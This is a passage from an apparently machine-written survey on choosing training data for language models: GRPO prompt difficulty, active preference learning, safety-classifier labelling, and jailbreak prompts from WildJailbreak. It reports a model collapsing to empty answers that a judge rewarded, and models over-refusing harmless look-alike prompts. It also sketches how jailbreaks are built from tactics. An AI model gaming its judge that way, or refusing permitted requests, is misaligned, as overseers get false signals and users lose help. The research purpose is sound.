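| 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Both columns peak at 0.5 and fall off in much the same way, so GRPO gets most of its signal from the same range of $p$ that uncertainty sampling selects from. However, the classifier's $p$ is its own estimate and can be badly wrong, while GRPO's $p$ is a success rate measured by checking answers against a key.

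Confident mistakes are therefore less useful for GRPO than for training a classifier. A classifier can learn a lot from a white dog that it misclassifies as a cat, because training on the correct label raises that label's probability. GRPO can only reinforce answers that the model has produced, so if the model gets a problem wrong every time, having the correct answer in the answer key doesn't help. Larger groups help somewhat. With 64 rollouts, a prompt with a success rate of 0.01 gives a mixed group 47% of the time, but each group needs eight times as much sampling.

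The formula describes a single update, but $p$ changes as the model learns. A prompt that starts at 0.8 may soon reach 1 and stop contributing. A prompt that starts at 0.1 may supply more mixed groups over a long run, because its $p$ can pass through the whole middle of the range as it rises.

### The case for the hardest prompts

Pikus and colleagues base their argument for hard prompts on this effect. They ranked the prompts in each training pool by success rate, then trained on the hardest tenth, the easiest tenth, the tenth nearest the median, or a random tenth. Each run made 1,000 updates, each using one prompt and eight rollouts. Besides GSM8K, they used a puzzle in which the model tracks seven objects through a series of swaps. The table shows each run's gain in test accuracy, in percentage points.

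| Task and model | Easy | Medium | Random | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| GSM8K, Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 36.2 | 37.3 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 40.3 |
| Objects, Qwen3-4B | 0.8 | −3.2 | −1.6 | 13.6 |
| Objects, Qwen3-14B | 3.2 | 10.1 | 12.5 | 22.4 |
| Objects, Phi-4 | 29.6 | 28.8 | 28.8 | 32.8 |

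Hard prompts gave the best results in every row. The paper's most striking gap, over 30 points, is between hard and easy prompts. Hard prompts beat the random baseline by one to five points on GSM8K and by four to 15 on the object puzzle. The puzzle results rest on very little data. The puzzle dataset has 250 problems, half of them reserved for testing, so a tenth of the training half is 12 prompts.

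To explain the ranking, Pikus and colleagues measured the "learnable percentage", the share of updates in which the group was mixed. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, this was 3.7% with easy prompts, 24.5% with medium, 19.0% with random and 34.1% with hard. Across all their models and selections, it accounted for about two thirds of the variation in gains ($R^2=0.66$). Easy prompts waste most of the training. But the measure doesn't explain everything. Random prompts gave Qwen3-4B a larger gain than medium ones despite having fewer mixed groups. For Llama, hard prompts had over twice the learnable percentage of easy ones (55.2% against 20.9%), but their gain was less than four points larger.

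"Medium" here means near the pool's median success rate, which need not be near 0.5. At the start of training, prompts with a success rate of 0.5 would almost always give mixed groups. The medium prompts did so in only 19–25% of GSM8K updates for the two Qwen models and Phi-4, so their success rates probably either started well away from 0.5 or quickly moved away from it. These results therefore aren't good evidence against training on prompts with intermediate success rates.

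In another experiment, Pikus and colleagues split the prompts into harder and easier groups at a success rate of 25%. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B reached 84% accuracy after training on the harder prompts, 68% after training on an equal number of easier ones, and 77% after training on both kinds. The exception was Qwen3-8B on the object puzzle, which scored slightly higher after training on all the prompts (84%) than after training on only the harder ones (81%).

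They also tested whether the benefit carries over to harder mathematics, using 15 problems from the 2025 AIME competition. A problem counted as solved if any of eight attempts was correct. Qwen3-4B solved five problems before training, six after training on hard GSM8K prompts, five after training on either easy or random prompts, and four after training on medium ones. A lead of one problem is too small to show that training on hard prompts generalises better.

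### Labels, sampling and low starting accuracy

Computing a success rate requires the correct answer to every prompt in the pool, including the 90% that the selection discards. Hard-prompt selection therefore saves no labels when an answer key doesn't already exist, although the paper presents it as a way to use a limited annotation budget. It also adds sampling. Scoring 7,473 GSM8K problems with five rollouts each takes about 37,000 rollouts, on top of the 8,000 used for training. Random selection needs only the 8,000 training rollouts and answers for a tenth of the problems.

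Low starting accuracy may explain part of the gap. Since Qwen3-4B gained 34 points on GSM8K, it can't have started above 66%. In the experiment that split prompts at 25%, it fell below that threshold on 409 of 1,000 GSM8K problems. Yet the same untrained model solved a third of the AIME problems, which are far harder than school arithmetic, within eight attempts. Many of the GSM8K failures probably came from something other than bad arithmetic, such as answers that ran past the length limit or that the checking program couldn't read.

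If so, the "hard" set would contain many prompts on which the model's approach was right but its answer was badly presented. GRPO could correct the presentation quickly and raise the score by many points, whereas the easy set would offer few chances to learn it. A random set would also contain many such prompts, which would explain why random selection came so close to hard selection on GSM8K. Llama's gain of 36.5 points from the prompts it already answered best also fits this explanation. A retest with a longer limit and a less strict answer checker would show how much of the gap remains.

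Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found a similar problem when they checked seven other popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models. Most of the papers reported accuracies for the untrained model that were well below the official figures. In quite a few cases, the trained model did worse than the untrained model did when properly evaluated.

### Medium prompts against hard ones

Other experiments favour prompts of intermediate difficulty. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) used MATH, a set of 7,500 competition-style training problems. (RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, means training on answers that a program can check.) It compared hard problems, which the untrained model failed in all eight attempts, with problems that the model solved at least once. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

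| Model | Untrained | All problems | Solved at least once | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 30.9 | 37.6 | 38.1 | 31.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.1 | 46.7 | 47.6 | 35.4 |

A third model, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, showed the same order with smaller differences. Training without the unsolved problems beat training on the full dataset by a point or less. Training only on unsolved problems barely improved the smaller Qwen model and left the larger one slightly worse than before.

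This contradicts Pikus and colleagues less than it seems. Their hard prompts were the hardest tenth of a fairly easy pool, and on GSM8K between 30% and 55% of the groups drawn from them were mixed. If a small model fails a MATH problem eight times out of eight, its success rate on that problem may be close to zero, in which case nearly all the groups drawn from it are uniform.

Some hard problems harmed the model when it eventually earned a reward on them. The version of GRPO that divides by the standard deviation gives a correct answer an advantage of about +2.6 when it is the only success in a group of eight, compared with +1 when half the group is correct. If the single success was a lucky guess, training strongly reinforces guessing. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was trained on a single geometry problem for which it had earned the reward by stating the final number with no working.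 Over 58 updates, its average answer shrank from 511 tokens to 46, and its accuracy on 500 other problems fell from 65.0% to 48.4%.

Problems with a wrong answer in the key are also classed as hard, as mislabeled examples were when selection used loss. One problem in the paper is to find the total cost of taking nine pills a day for 14 days, when each day's pills cost $41. The correct answer is $574, but the key lists $41. A model that answers correctly therefore has a success rate of zero, and it gets a reward only if it fails to multiply by 14.

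Yadav, Yadav and Goyal, in *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026), also found little benefit from the hardest MATH problems. They used the dataset's own difficulty levels, from 1 to 5, and models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Training on levels 1 to 3 did about as well as training on all five and took roughly 45% as many steps. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a random subset of the same size did worse than the full set, so using less data doesn't by itself explain the result. But easy problems alone aren't always enough. On a counting task in *Learning from Less*, 100 problems of mixed difficulty worked as well as 500 easy ones.

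Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, measured difficulty repeatedly during training. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, computed each prompt's success rate from its eight current rollouts, and updated the model only on prompts whose rate fell within a chosen band. One version stayed in a medium band, from 0.375 to 0.625. Another moved through five overlapping bands from easy to hard, advancing when accuracy on a separate set of problems stopped improving.

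Averaged over three runs, the medium band reached 64.5% test accuracy, about the same as ordinary GRPO on all prompts (64.4%). The staged version reached 65.9% while training on the band from 0.25 to 0.5, then fell to 64.1% after 100 more updates on the hardest band, from 0.125 to 0.375. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the staged version's lead over the medium band is about 19 problems. The lead appeared in all three runs, and the comparison if anything favored the other versions, because Li and colleagues reported those at their best test result.

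Li and colleagues also found that difficulty scores go out of date quickly. Of 270 problems that began in the medium band, only 56 were still there at the end of an ordinary training run. These counts used 32 rollouts per problem, so measurement noise can explain only part of the movement. The scores used to choose prompts during training are noisier because they come from eight rollouts, and a prompt with a true rate of exactly 0.5 then lands outside the medium band 29% of the time. The problems' order was much more stable than their band, with a rank correlation of 0.81 between start and finish. That may be why training in a fixed easy-to-hard order based on the original scores still reached 65.2%, more than selecting from the medium band with fresh scores.

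Selecting moderately difficult prompts during training can also save time. Pikus and colleagues describe work by Sun and colleagues that combined this selection with reusing recent rollouts and reached a target accuracy 25–65% faster than ordinary GRPO. Some of that saving came from reusing rollouts.

The evidence is consistent with choosing prompts that the current model solves sometimes, but probably less than half the time. Hard prompts are a safer choice when the training data includes the correct output, as translation data normally does. *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026) trained a translation system to use prescribed terms. Replacing easy examples with the same number of hard ones raised its accuracy on those terms from 78.7% to 89.9%. However, training on a random sample came within 1.3 points of training on only hard examples, because the collection already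 had many hard sentences.

### Choosing prompts without an answer key

To save labels, a selection method has to score prompts before anyone has supplied the correct answers. One option is to sample several answers from the model and measure their disagreement by the entropy of the final answers. This is uncertainty sampling applied to answers instead of wording. It gives a low score to prompts that the model always gets wrong in the same way, which does no harm under GRPO because those prompts provide no training signal. But it gives a high score to prompts where the answers are all different and all wrong, which also provide no signal.

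In *Single-Rollout Hidden-State Dynamics for Training-Free RLVR Data Selection*, Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026) compared this score with random selection and with their own method. Their method samples one answer per prompt and records the model's hidden states (the numbers it computes internally) at the start and end of the reasoning. It favours prompts that change the hidden states a lot and differ from the prompts already chosen. Only the chosen prompts need labels.

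With a budget of only seven of 350 mathematics problems, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 53.7% with random selection, 56.0% with answer disagreement and 62.7% with the hidden-state method. With ten of about 10,200 medical questions, another small model reached 45.3%, 46.0% and 50.4% respectively. Answer disagreement therefore did little better than random selection, and slightly worse with 20 medical questions. The hidden-state method's lead shrank to about two points on two larger models.

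The figures for random selection are averages over five selections, while each of the others comes from a single selection. The mathematics test had only 150 problems, which gives each score a standard error of about four points. Seven random problems raised accuracy from 40.0% to 53.7%, and it's hard to believe that the model learned that much mathematics from them. As with GSM8K, part of the gain may come from learning how to present an answer.

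### Choosing answer pairs for preference training

Many requests have no answer that a program can check. Preference training needs only a judgement about which of two answers is better, so active learning can choose both the prompts and the pairs of answers to send for labelling. Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, did this for DPO, the method that trains directly on preferred and rejected answers. Each round has five steps:

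1. Draw a few thousand prompts at random, or draw several times as many and keep those with the highest entropy, estimated from eight sampled answers.
2. Generate two answers to each prompt with the current model.
3. Rank the pairs by the gap between the two answers' estimated rewards, and keep the 128 pairs with the largest gaps.
4. Ask the oracle, here GPT-4, which answer in each pair is better.
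5. Retrain the original model on all the pairs labelled so far.

The estimated reward comes from the model itself. DPO treats an answer as good to the extent that training has made it more likely:

$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for the model before preference training and $\beta$ is a constant. Step 1 favours prompts about which the model is uncertain, but step 3 does the opposite of uncertainty sampling and picks the pairs that the model ranks most confidently.

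Muldrew and colleagues' reason is that confident mistakes cause large updates. DPO weights each pair by

$$w=\sigma\bigl(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\bigr),$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the oracle preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With a reward gap of 3, the weight is 0.95 if the model ranked the pair wrongly and 0.05 if it ranked it correctly. A pair with no gap always gets 0.5.

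But the weight alone can't explain why large gaps would help. If the model's confident rankings are wrong half the time, the average weight of these pairs is also 0.5, and if they're wrong less often, it is lower. Pairs with a large gap may help for another reason, such as containing two clearly different answers that the oracle can label reliably. *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* gives some support to this. It found that training on pairs with a large difference in quality consistently worked better than training on close ones when the scores came from a reward model that it treated as perfectly accurate.

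Muldrew and colleagues tested two models with about 800 million parameters. One continued film reviews in a positive tone, and the other summarised Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the reviews with the original model's and the summaries with ones written by people. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's text, averaged over nine runs.

| Task and number of labels | Random | Entropy only | Reward gap only | Both |
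|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 256 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Reviews, 512 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Reviews, 768 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Summaries, 512 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

Choosing examples by entropy alone did about as well as choosing at random. Choosing by the reward gap did clearly better, and 512 labels chosen using both criteria gave slightly better results on reviews than 768 chosen at random. When the reward gap was used alone, its lead narrowed from six points to two as the number of labels grew. There was no clear difference after the first 128 labels, as expected, because the model had not yet learned anything about the oracle's preferences.

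*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) takes the more traditional approach of looking for pairs with high epistemic uncertainty. It also rewards variety among the prompts to avoid choosing near copies.

### Active selection with newer models

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested Muldrew and colleagues' combined strategy on newer models with roughly two to seven billion parameters. The models generated fresh answers throughout training, and a judge labelled the selected pairs. The tasks covered harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions, and the judges ranged from a weak reward model to GPT-5. The paper measured how often the judge preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's. It also measured the change in accuracy on seven general benchmarks, to detect damage to the model's other abilities.

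Active selection had a higher average win rate than random selection in ten of 27 combinations of task, judge and model: six of 12 on harmlessness, one of six on helpfulness and three of nine on following instructions. Many of the differences were within the variation between runs, but some were large. When GPT-5-mini judged Qwen3-1.7B on harmlessness, random selection won 85% of comparisons and active selection 66%. One round of selection and training took 181 seconds with active selection and nine seconds with random selection.

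The best results for active selection came from Gemma-2B on harmlessness. With the Beaver reward model as the judge, random selection lowered average benchmark accuracy by 9.6 points, while active selection left it unchanged. With the weak reward model, accuracy fell by 12.4 points under random selection and 0.4 points under active selection. These figures are averages over three runs that differed widely. The 9.6-point drop is about what would result if one run had collapsed and the other two had been fine.

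Oh and colleagues describe one run in which Gemma-2B collapsed. Its answers shrank from an average of 206 characters to none by update 500, while its win rate against the starting model rose above 70%. Empty answers are harmless, and the judge evidently preferred them. A rising win rate is therefore weak evidence that safety training has worked unless someone also checks that the model still answers questions.

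Active selection didn't reliably prevent such collapses. On the instruction-following data, with Skywork, a strong reward model, as the judge, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-1.7B each lost more than nine points on average under both active and random selection. Llama-3.2-3B lost 10.4 points with random selection under Skywork, but under the weak reward model it lost 9.4 points with active selection and gained one point with random selection. With three runs per combination, it's hard to say whether active selection made collapses less likely overall.

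The difference from Muldrew and colleagues' results may come partly from the number of labels. They stopped at 768, when their advantage was already shrinking, whereas Oh and colleagues ran 625 updates of 64 pairs each. The models also differ. Oh and colleagues suggest that newer models have already learned so much that preference training mostly adjusts their style, and that a random sample of their own answers is good enough for this. They tested only one selection strategy and no very large models, so other methods could still do better.

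Selection may also matter more under GRPO than under DPO. In Pikus and colleagues' GSM8K runs with Qwen and Phi-4, random prompts gave a mixed group of correct and incorrect answers in only about one update in five, so choosing better prompts could recover a lot of wasted training. In preference training, the judge has to pick a winner, so every labelled pair changes the model at least a little. The scores also differ in quality, because a success rate comes from checking real answers, while the reward gap comes from the model that is still learning the preferences.

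Whether selection saves money also depends on who supplies the labels. With an automatic judge, a label may cost less than the computation needed to decide whether to ask for it. If skilled people compare the answers, three minutes of computation per batch could cost less than the labeling it saves, provided that the chosen pairs reduce the number of labels needed. Shen and colleagues' method for reward models has an advantage because retraining takes only minutes.

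## Finding examples for safety classifiers

A safety classifier estimates the probability that a text breaks a rule, such as a ban on threats or on encouraging self-harm. Companies run these classifiers on social media posts and on the prompts and answers of language models. Classical active learning applies almost unchanged, because each text has a fixed set of possible labels and the classifier gives a probability for each. As with Lewis and Gale's newswire categories, unlabelled text is plentiful, people have to supply the labels, and positive examples are rare.

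### Why random labels find so few violations

Suppose one message in 1,000 is a violation and a company can pay for 10,000 labels. A random sample would contain about ten violations. Ten examples can't cover the many ways people threaten each other, and by the 5,000th harmless message the classifier is learning very little. Some categories are even rarer. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports self-harm in 0.04% of the user prompts sampled at OpenAI, and hateful threats in 0.017%. At that rate, a random sample of 10,000 prompts would contain fewer than two hateful threats on average, and none about 18% of the time.

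Even a poor classifier makes violations easier to find. In a pool of a million messages containing 1,000 violations, a first classifier might give a high score to half of the violations and 2% of the harmless messages. The high-scoring group would then contain 500 violations and 19,980 harmless messages. Using all 10,000 labels on this group would find about 244 violations, 24 times as many as random selection. However, the other 500 violations would be among the 979,520 low-scoring messages, where it takes about 2,000 labels to find one.

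### OpenAI's moderation classifier

Markov and colleagues used this effect to train OpenAI's moderation classifier, which gives a separate score for each of eight categories. Each round of their 2022 pipeline had four steps:

1. Draw a large amount of text at random from the company's real traffic, mask personal information, and score it with the latest classifier.
2. Select texts in three ways at once: at random from the whole sample, at random from those scoring above a threshold in some category, and by uncertainty sampling.
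3. Combine the selections and sample from them again, weighting each group of texts with the same metadata by the square root of its size. A group 100 times larger than another gets only ten times the weight.
4. Send the chosen texts to human annotators, add the results to the training set and retrain.

The random stream keeps part of the data representative of real traffic. The high-scoring stream finds likely violations as well as harmless text that the classifier confidently flags. Earlier versions of the classifier rated "black women" as hateful with high confidence, a mistake that uncertainty sampling would miss. Choosing likely members of a category did badly in Lewis and Gale's experiment, but there it was used alone. OpenAI changed the proportions of the three streams over time, depending on which categories most needed work.

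The first round needs a classifier before suitable data exists to train one. For categories that public datasets barely covered, such as self-harm, GPT-3 wrote the first examples from templates that specified details like the narrator and the type of text. Some subcategories still had very few violations after several rounds, so the researchers had GPT-3 write more texts in the style of the real violations and sent them to annotators. Adding a large amount of synthetic text without checking its labels made the classifier worse.

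Rarity also makes the annotators' work hard to check. If one text in 1,000 is a violation, an annotator who marks everything as safe is right 99.9% of the time. For each category, auditors therefore reviewed ten texts that annotators had labelled as violations and ten that the classifier scored above 50%. To find further mistakes, the team split the training set in half, trained a model on each half and used it to check the labels in the other. They audited some of the disagreements, and if more than 30% of the audited labels were wrong, annotators relabelled all the texts in disagreement.

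To compare the pipeline with random selection, Markov and colleagues trained a classifier on 6,000 labelled public texts and then ran three rounds with each method. In each round, they scored 500,000 texts from real traffic and selected about 2,000 for labelling. The table shows how many of the selected texts were violations.

| Category | Random selection | Active selection | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
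| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17.1 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 20.7 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 11.7 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3 |

About 40% of the actively selected texts broke at least one rule, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. The ratios for the rarest categories are rough, since 0.03% of the 6,000 random texts is only about two texts.

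Finding more violations is useful only if it improves the classifier. On about 5,500 other texts from real traffic, active selection improved the classifier more than random selection did in every category, and by up to ten times for rare ones. Performance was measured by the area under the precision–recall curve, where precision is the share of flagged texts that are violations and recall is the share of violations that the classifier flags. A classifier that guesses at random has an area about equal to the share of violations, so a tenfold improvement in a rare category can start from a score near zero. A random sample of 5,500 texts would also contain only about five cases of self-harm, which makes the score for that category very unstable.

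The experiment compared one run of each method and did not test the three streams separately. It supports the mixture as a whole, but most of the gain could have come from the high-scoring stream, with uncertainty sampling contributing little. Labelled text from real traffic clearly helped. In another experiment, adding 60,000 such texts to a classifier's public and synthetic training data raised its score on self-harm from 0.086 to 0.621.

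### Steering a language model towards rare scenarios

When real examples of violations are scarce, a language model can write more, but it tends to produce common scenarios and neglect rare ones. *Active Learning for Robust and Representative LLM Generation in Safety-Critical Scenarios* (Hassan, Sicilia and Alikhani, 2024) used active learning to choose which real examples the model should imitate. Its classifier sorted Reddit posts into self-harm, medical advice, legal advice, financial advice, non-medical emergencies and harmless posts. Most of these categories cover situations in which a general chatbot should be careful, rather than violations in the moderation sense.

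The method first grouped a pool of about 11,000 posts into clusters of similar posts. In each round, it took the posts with the highest entropy from each cluster, 20 in all, and a person labelled them. GPT-3.5 then wrote five variations of each post that were meant to keep its label. For example, "What is this rash?" became "Is this skin reddening normal?" The classifier, a small BERT model, was then retrained on all the labelled posts and their variations. Five rounds produced 100 human labels and 500 variations.

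Hassan and colleagues built three more training sets of 600 posts in the same way, except that they chose the posts at random for one, by entropy without clusters for another, and by core-set selection for the third. The full dataset has 5,400 examples, including 150 starting examples, 150 for development and 2,700 for testing.

Emergencies were the rarest class, at about 3% of the test set. The clustered set contained 30 examples of them, the entropy set 24, the random set 12 and the core-set selection none. Each labelled post contributes six examples, so the clustered method's advantage over random selection was about three real posts. The core-set result shows that spreading a selection across the pool doesn't guarantee it will include a rare class.

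The researchers also trained four models that had not been used to choose the data. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged so that each class counts equally.

| Model | Random | Entropy | Core-set | Clusters and entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT cased (chose the data) | 63.7 | 63.2 | 66.1 | 66.3 |
| BERT uncased | 66.0 | 65.4 | 66.5 | 65.6 |
| RoBERTa | 67.2 | 68.2 | 66.3 | 71.6 |
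| DistilBERT cased | 57.5 | 63.9 | 63.4 | 65.1 |
| DistilBERT uncased | 65.4 | 66.3 | 65.8 | 70.0 |

Compared with random selection, the clustered data improved three of the four outside models by 4.4 to 7.6 points and made the fourth slightly worse. This is better than Lowell and colleagues found when they used one model to select data for another, though all five models here are closely related.

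RoBERTa's overall accuracy rose by only 0.6 points, so its gain of 4.4 points in F1 came mainly from the smaller classes. With six classes, a rise of 26 points in the F1 of emergencies alone would produce it. A safety team may want that kind of gain, but because the classes are small, a handful of posts could account for much of it. Hassan and colleagues built each training set only once, so chance could have played a large part. The original label also doesn't always fit the variations. From a post asking where to get nerve agent antidote pens, GPT-3.5 produced a question about EpiPens for severe allergies, which kept the label for a non-medical emergency.

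Entropy works here because the classifier has only six possible outputs. *Coherence-Driven Multimodal Safety Dialogue with Active Learning for Embodied Agents* (Hassan, Chung et al., 2025) studies a system that writes safety advice in conversation. The method keeps the clusters but replaces entropy with another language model's rating of the system's replies. It selects hard examples rather than uncertain ones, picking the situations in which the replies scored worst on safety, resolving the danger and the user's mood.

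### How newer classifiers get their data

Google used clusters and uncertainty on a larger scale for ShieldGemma, a family of classifiers for language model prompts and answers. *ShieldGemma* (2024) describes a pool of about 134,000 texts, most of them synthetic. An earlier model, Gemma 1, estimated the probability that each text broke a rule. Google favoured texts with probabilities near 0.5, kept 10% of those with confident scores in case the model was wrong, and then took texts from each cluster in turn. This left 15,000 texts, which three people labelled by majority vote. The classifiers beat several competitors, but without a comparison to random selection, it isn't clear how much the selection method contributed.

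Many classifiers from 2025 and 2026 skip the active learning loop and reuse public, human-labelled datasets. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) trains one version of its model on each of three such datasets. *GLiGuard* (2026) also starts from a public dataset, then uses GPT-4.1 to add finer labels, such as the type of harm, to the unsafe examples only. Reusing datasets reduces the need for new labels and doesn't require an uncertainty score. Other developers generate difficult cases instead of searching for them. In *ShieldGemma 2*, Zeng, Kurniawan and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline that produces adversarial training images.

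Some teams still select examples. *VLM as Policy* (2025) describes KuaiMod, a moderation model for short videos. The system collects widely viewed videos where user feedback contradicts the model's decision, and human reviewers decide the correct label before the model trains on them. User feedback can reveal confident mistakes that selection by the model's own probabilities would miss. *SafeLens* (2026) trains a video classifier on labeled data filtered by each example's estimated influence on the model. Accuracy was 3.7 points higher than with a random subset of the same size and class mix, so the gain can't come from including more of the rare classes.

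The largest claimed saving comes from Google Research (2025), which had people label advertisements near the decision boundary of a model that detects unsafe ones. According to a summary by the blogger joejoe1313 (2025), *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, 250 to 450 expert labels replaced about 100,000 labels from crowd workers, and a 3.25-billion-parameter model's agreement with the experts rose by 55–65%. That is a reduction of 220 to 400 times, while the 10,000 in the title refers to production systems. Because experts labelled the small set and crowd workers the large one, better labels may explain much of the gain. A random sample of 450 expert labels would have separated the effect of label quality from the effect of choosing examples near the boundary.

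Large language models can make most of the labelling unnecessary. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) discusses systems that put the written policy into a language model's prompt in place of a labelled training set. In *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) add retrieved examples to the prompt, which lets Google act on new kinds of violation within days, though someone still has to find the first examples.

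### Blind spots and disputed labels

A classifier can't be uncertain about a kind of violation it doesn't represent. Suppose drug dealers adopt a new code that reads like small talk about gardening. The classifier may give these messages a probability of 0.01, so neither the high-scoring stream nor uncertainty sampling will select them. A random stream can find them, but slowly. If they make up one message in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 messages has about a 10% chance of including one.

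Clustering helps when new messages look different from ordinary ones, but these don't. Developers therefore need sources outside the classifier, such as people who try to make it fail, or reports from users. User reports miss some harmful content because some people who see it were looking for it, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) points out.

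Uncertainty sampling also tends to select examples with noisy labels, because people often disagree about cases near the decision boundary. Suppose annotators choose the correct label under the policy 95% of the time on clear cases and 60% of the time on borderline ones. If they err independently, a majority vote of three is right 99% of the time on clear cases but only 65% on borderline ones. To make its annotators more consistent, OpenAI regularly discussed ambiguous cases with them and then added examples to the instructions.

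Annotators can disagree without any of them making an error. Markov and colleagues cite a 2016 study of hate speech by Waseem, in which agreement between the study's authors, amateur annotators and experts was only 14%. Feminist and anti-racist activists differed systematically from crowd workers. A majority vote would hide that difference and could remove the judgement of the people the speech targets. Markov and colleagues also describe work by Davani and others that kept each annotator's labels separate. This approach matched or beat training on combined labels, and its uncertainty estimates correlated with actual disagreement between annotators.

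Disagreement can also show which examples are worth sending to experts. *GMP* (2026), a moderation benchmark, uses a form of query by committee to grade its examples. Those with a unanimous vote count as simple, those with a majority count as medium, and those with full disagreement go to human experts, who are better qualified to label them.

### Error rates from a selected test set

A selected sample can be useful for training but misleading as a test set. In the example of a million messages, the first classifier caught 500 of the 1,000 violations. If a team tested it only on high-scoring messages, the test would include only violations it had caught, and its recall would appear to be 100% instead of 50%.

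A classifier's precision depends on the share of violations in the texts it judges. ShieldGemma's 4,500 test texts came from the same selected sample as its training texts, and about 41% of them broke a rule. A classifier that catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of harmless texts would have a precision of about 85% on this set. With the same error rates on traffic with one violation in 1,000, under 1% of its flags would be correct. The error rates would probably change too, because texts chosen for uncertainty are harder than ordinary messages. *BELLS-O* (2026) makes the opposite error by leaving borderline content out of its test set, in which only 300 of 1,400 texts are harmless.

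The simplest remedy is to set aside a random test set before any selection begins, but for rare violations it has to be very large. Dobi and colleagues use a method that needs fewer labels to estimate the share of Pinterest views that go to content breaking a rule. They sample items with a probability that rises with the number of views and a classifier's risk score, then divide each item's contribution to the estimate by its probability of selection. A small constant in the formula gives even low-scoring items some chance of selection. For the same number of labels, the samples contained six to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone.

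The correction is right on average but can be noisy. Suppose a team labels 1,000 high-scoring and 1,000 low-scoring messages from the pool of a million. Each high-scoring message represents about 20 messages in the pool, and each low-scoring one about 980. About 60% of the time, the low-scoring sample will contain no violations, and the estimate for the whole pool will be roughly 500. Finding just one violation in that sample raises the estimate to nearly 1,500. Relying too heavily on the classifier's score makes the estimate noisier. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, weighting by the risk score made the margin of error 46% narrower than weighting by views alone, but weighting by the fourth power of the score made it 2.9 times as wide as weighting by the score itself.

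Rare violations also magnify errors by the labeller, which at Pinterest is a language model. Suppose 0.1% of views go to violations, and the labeller catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless content. In a million views, it would count 900 real violations and 999 false ones, nearly doubling the apparent rate. If $\theta^{(L)}$ is the measured rate, $r$ the labeller's recall and $f$ its false positive rate, the true rate is

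$$\theta=\frac{\theta^{(L)}-f}{r-f}.$$

Here the correction gives (0.001899 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001), or 0.1%. It depends on accurate values of $r$ and $f$, and Dobi and colleagues warn that validation sets assembled for convenience can give wrong values for both. They instead have people check a random part of the daily sample, and find that most of the labeller's false positives are borderline content.

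## Choosing safety training prompts by how often the model fails

A safety classifier can catch a harmful answer after a language model has written it. Developers also train the model itself not to write such answers, using prompts paired with safe answers. To choose these prompts, Gupta and colleagues (May 2026) rank jailbreaks by harmful rate, the share of the model's own answers that judges label harmful, and train on those with the highest rates. They also test a random selection from the same pool, which gives direct evidence on whether choosing the hardest prompts helps.

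### WildJailbreak and its look-alikes

The prompts come from WildJailbreak, a public dataset introduced in *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024). The paper searched two large collections of chatbot conversations for tactics that real users had tried, such as presenting a harmful request as a joke. It extracted about 105,000 tactics with GPT-4's help and grouped them into 5,700 kinds. GPT-4 also wrote 50,050 direct harmful requests, and language models rewrote these as jailbreaks, each time applying two to seven randomly chosen tactics. Filters removed rewrites that had drifted off topic or lost their harmful purpose, leaving 82,728 jailbreaks for training.

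The dataset also has 78,706 look-alikes, which use the same tactics to make harmless requests. They are included because a model trained only on jailbreaks can learn to refuse any prompt that uses these tactics, even a harmless one. *WildTeaming at Scale* measured this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on general instruction data plus different parts of WildJailbreak. Without any safety data, the model gave harmful answers to 71.0% of held-out jailbreaks and refused 0.8% of held-out look-alikes. With jailbreaks added, it gave harmful answers to 1.0% of the jailbreaks but refused 54.8% of the look-alikes. With both added, it gave harmful answers to 2.5% of the jailbreaks and refused 2.8% of the look-alikes.

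### From 5,000 prompts to a training set

Gupta and colleagues' method has five steps:

1. Draw 5,000 jailbreaks at random from WildJailbreak and sample 64 answers to each from the model that will be trained.
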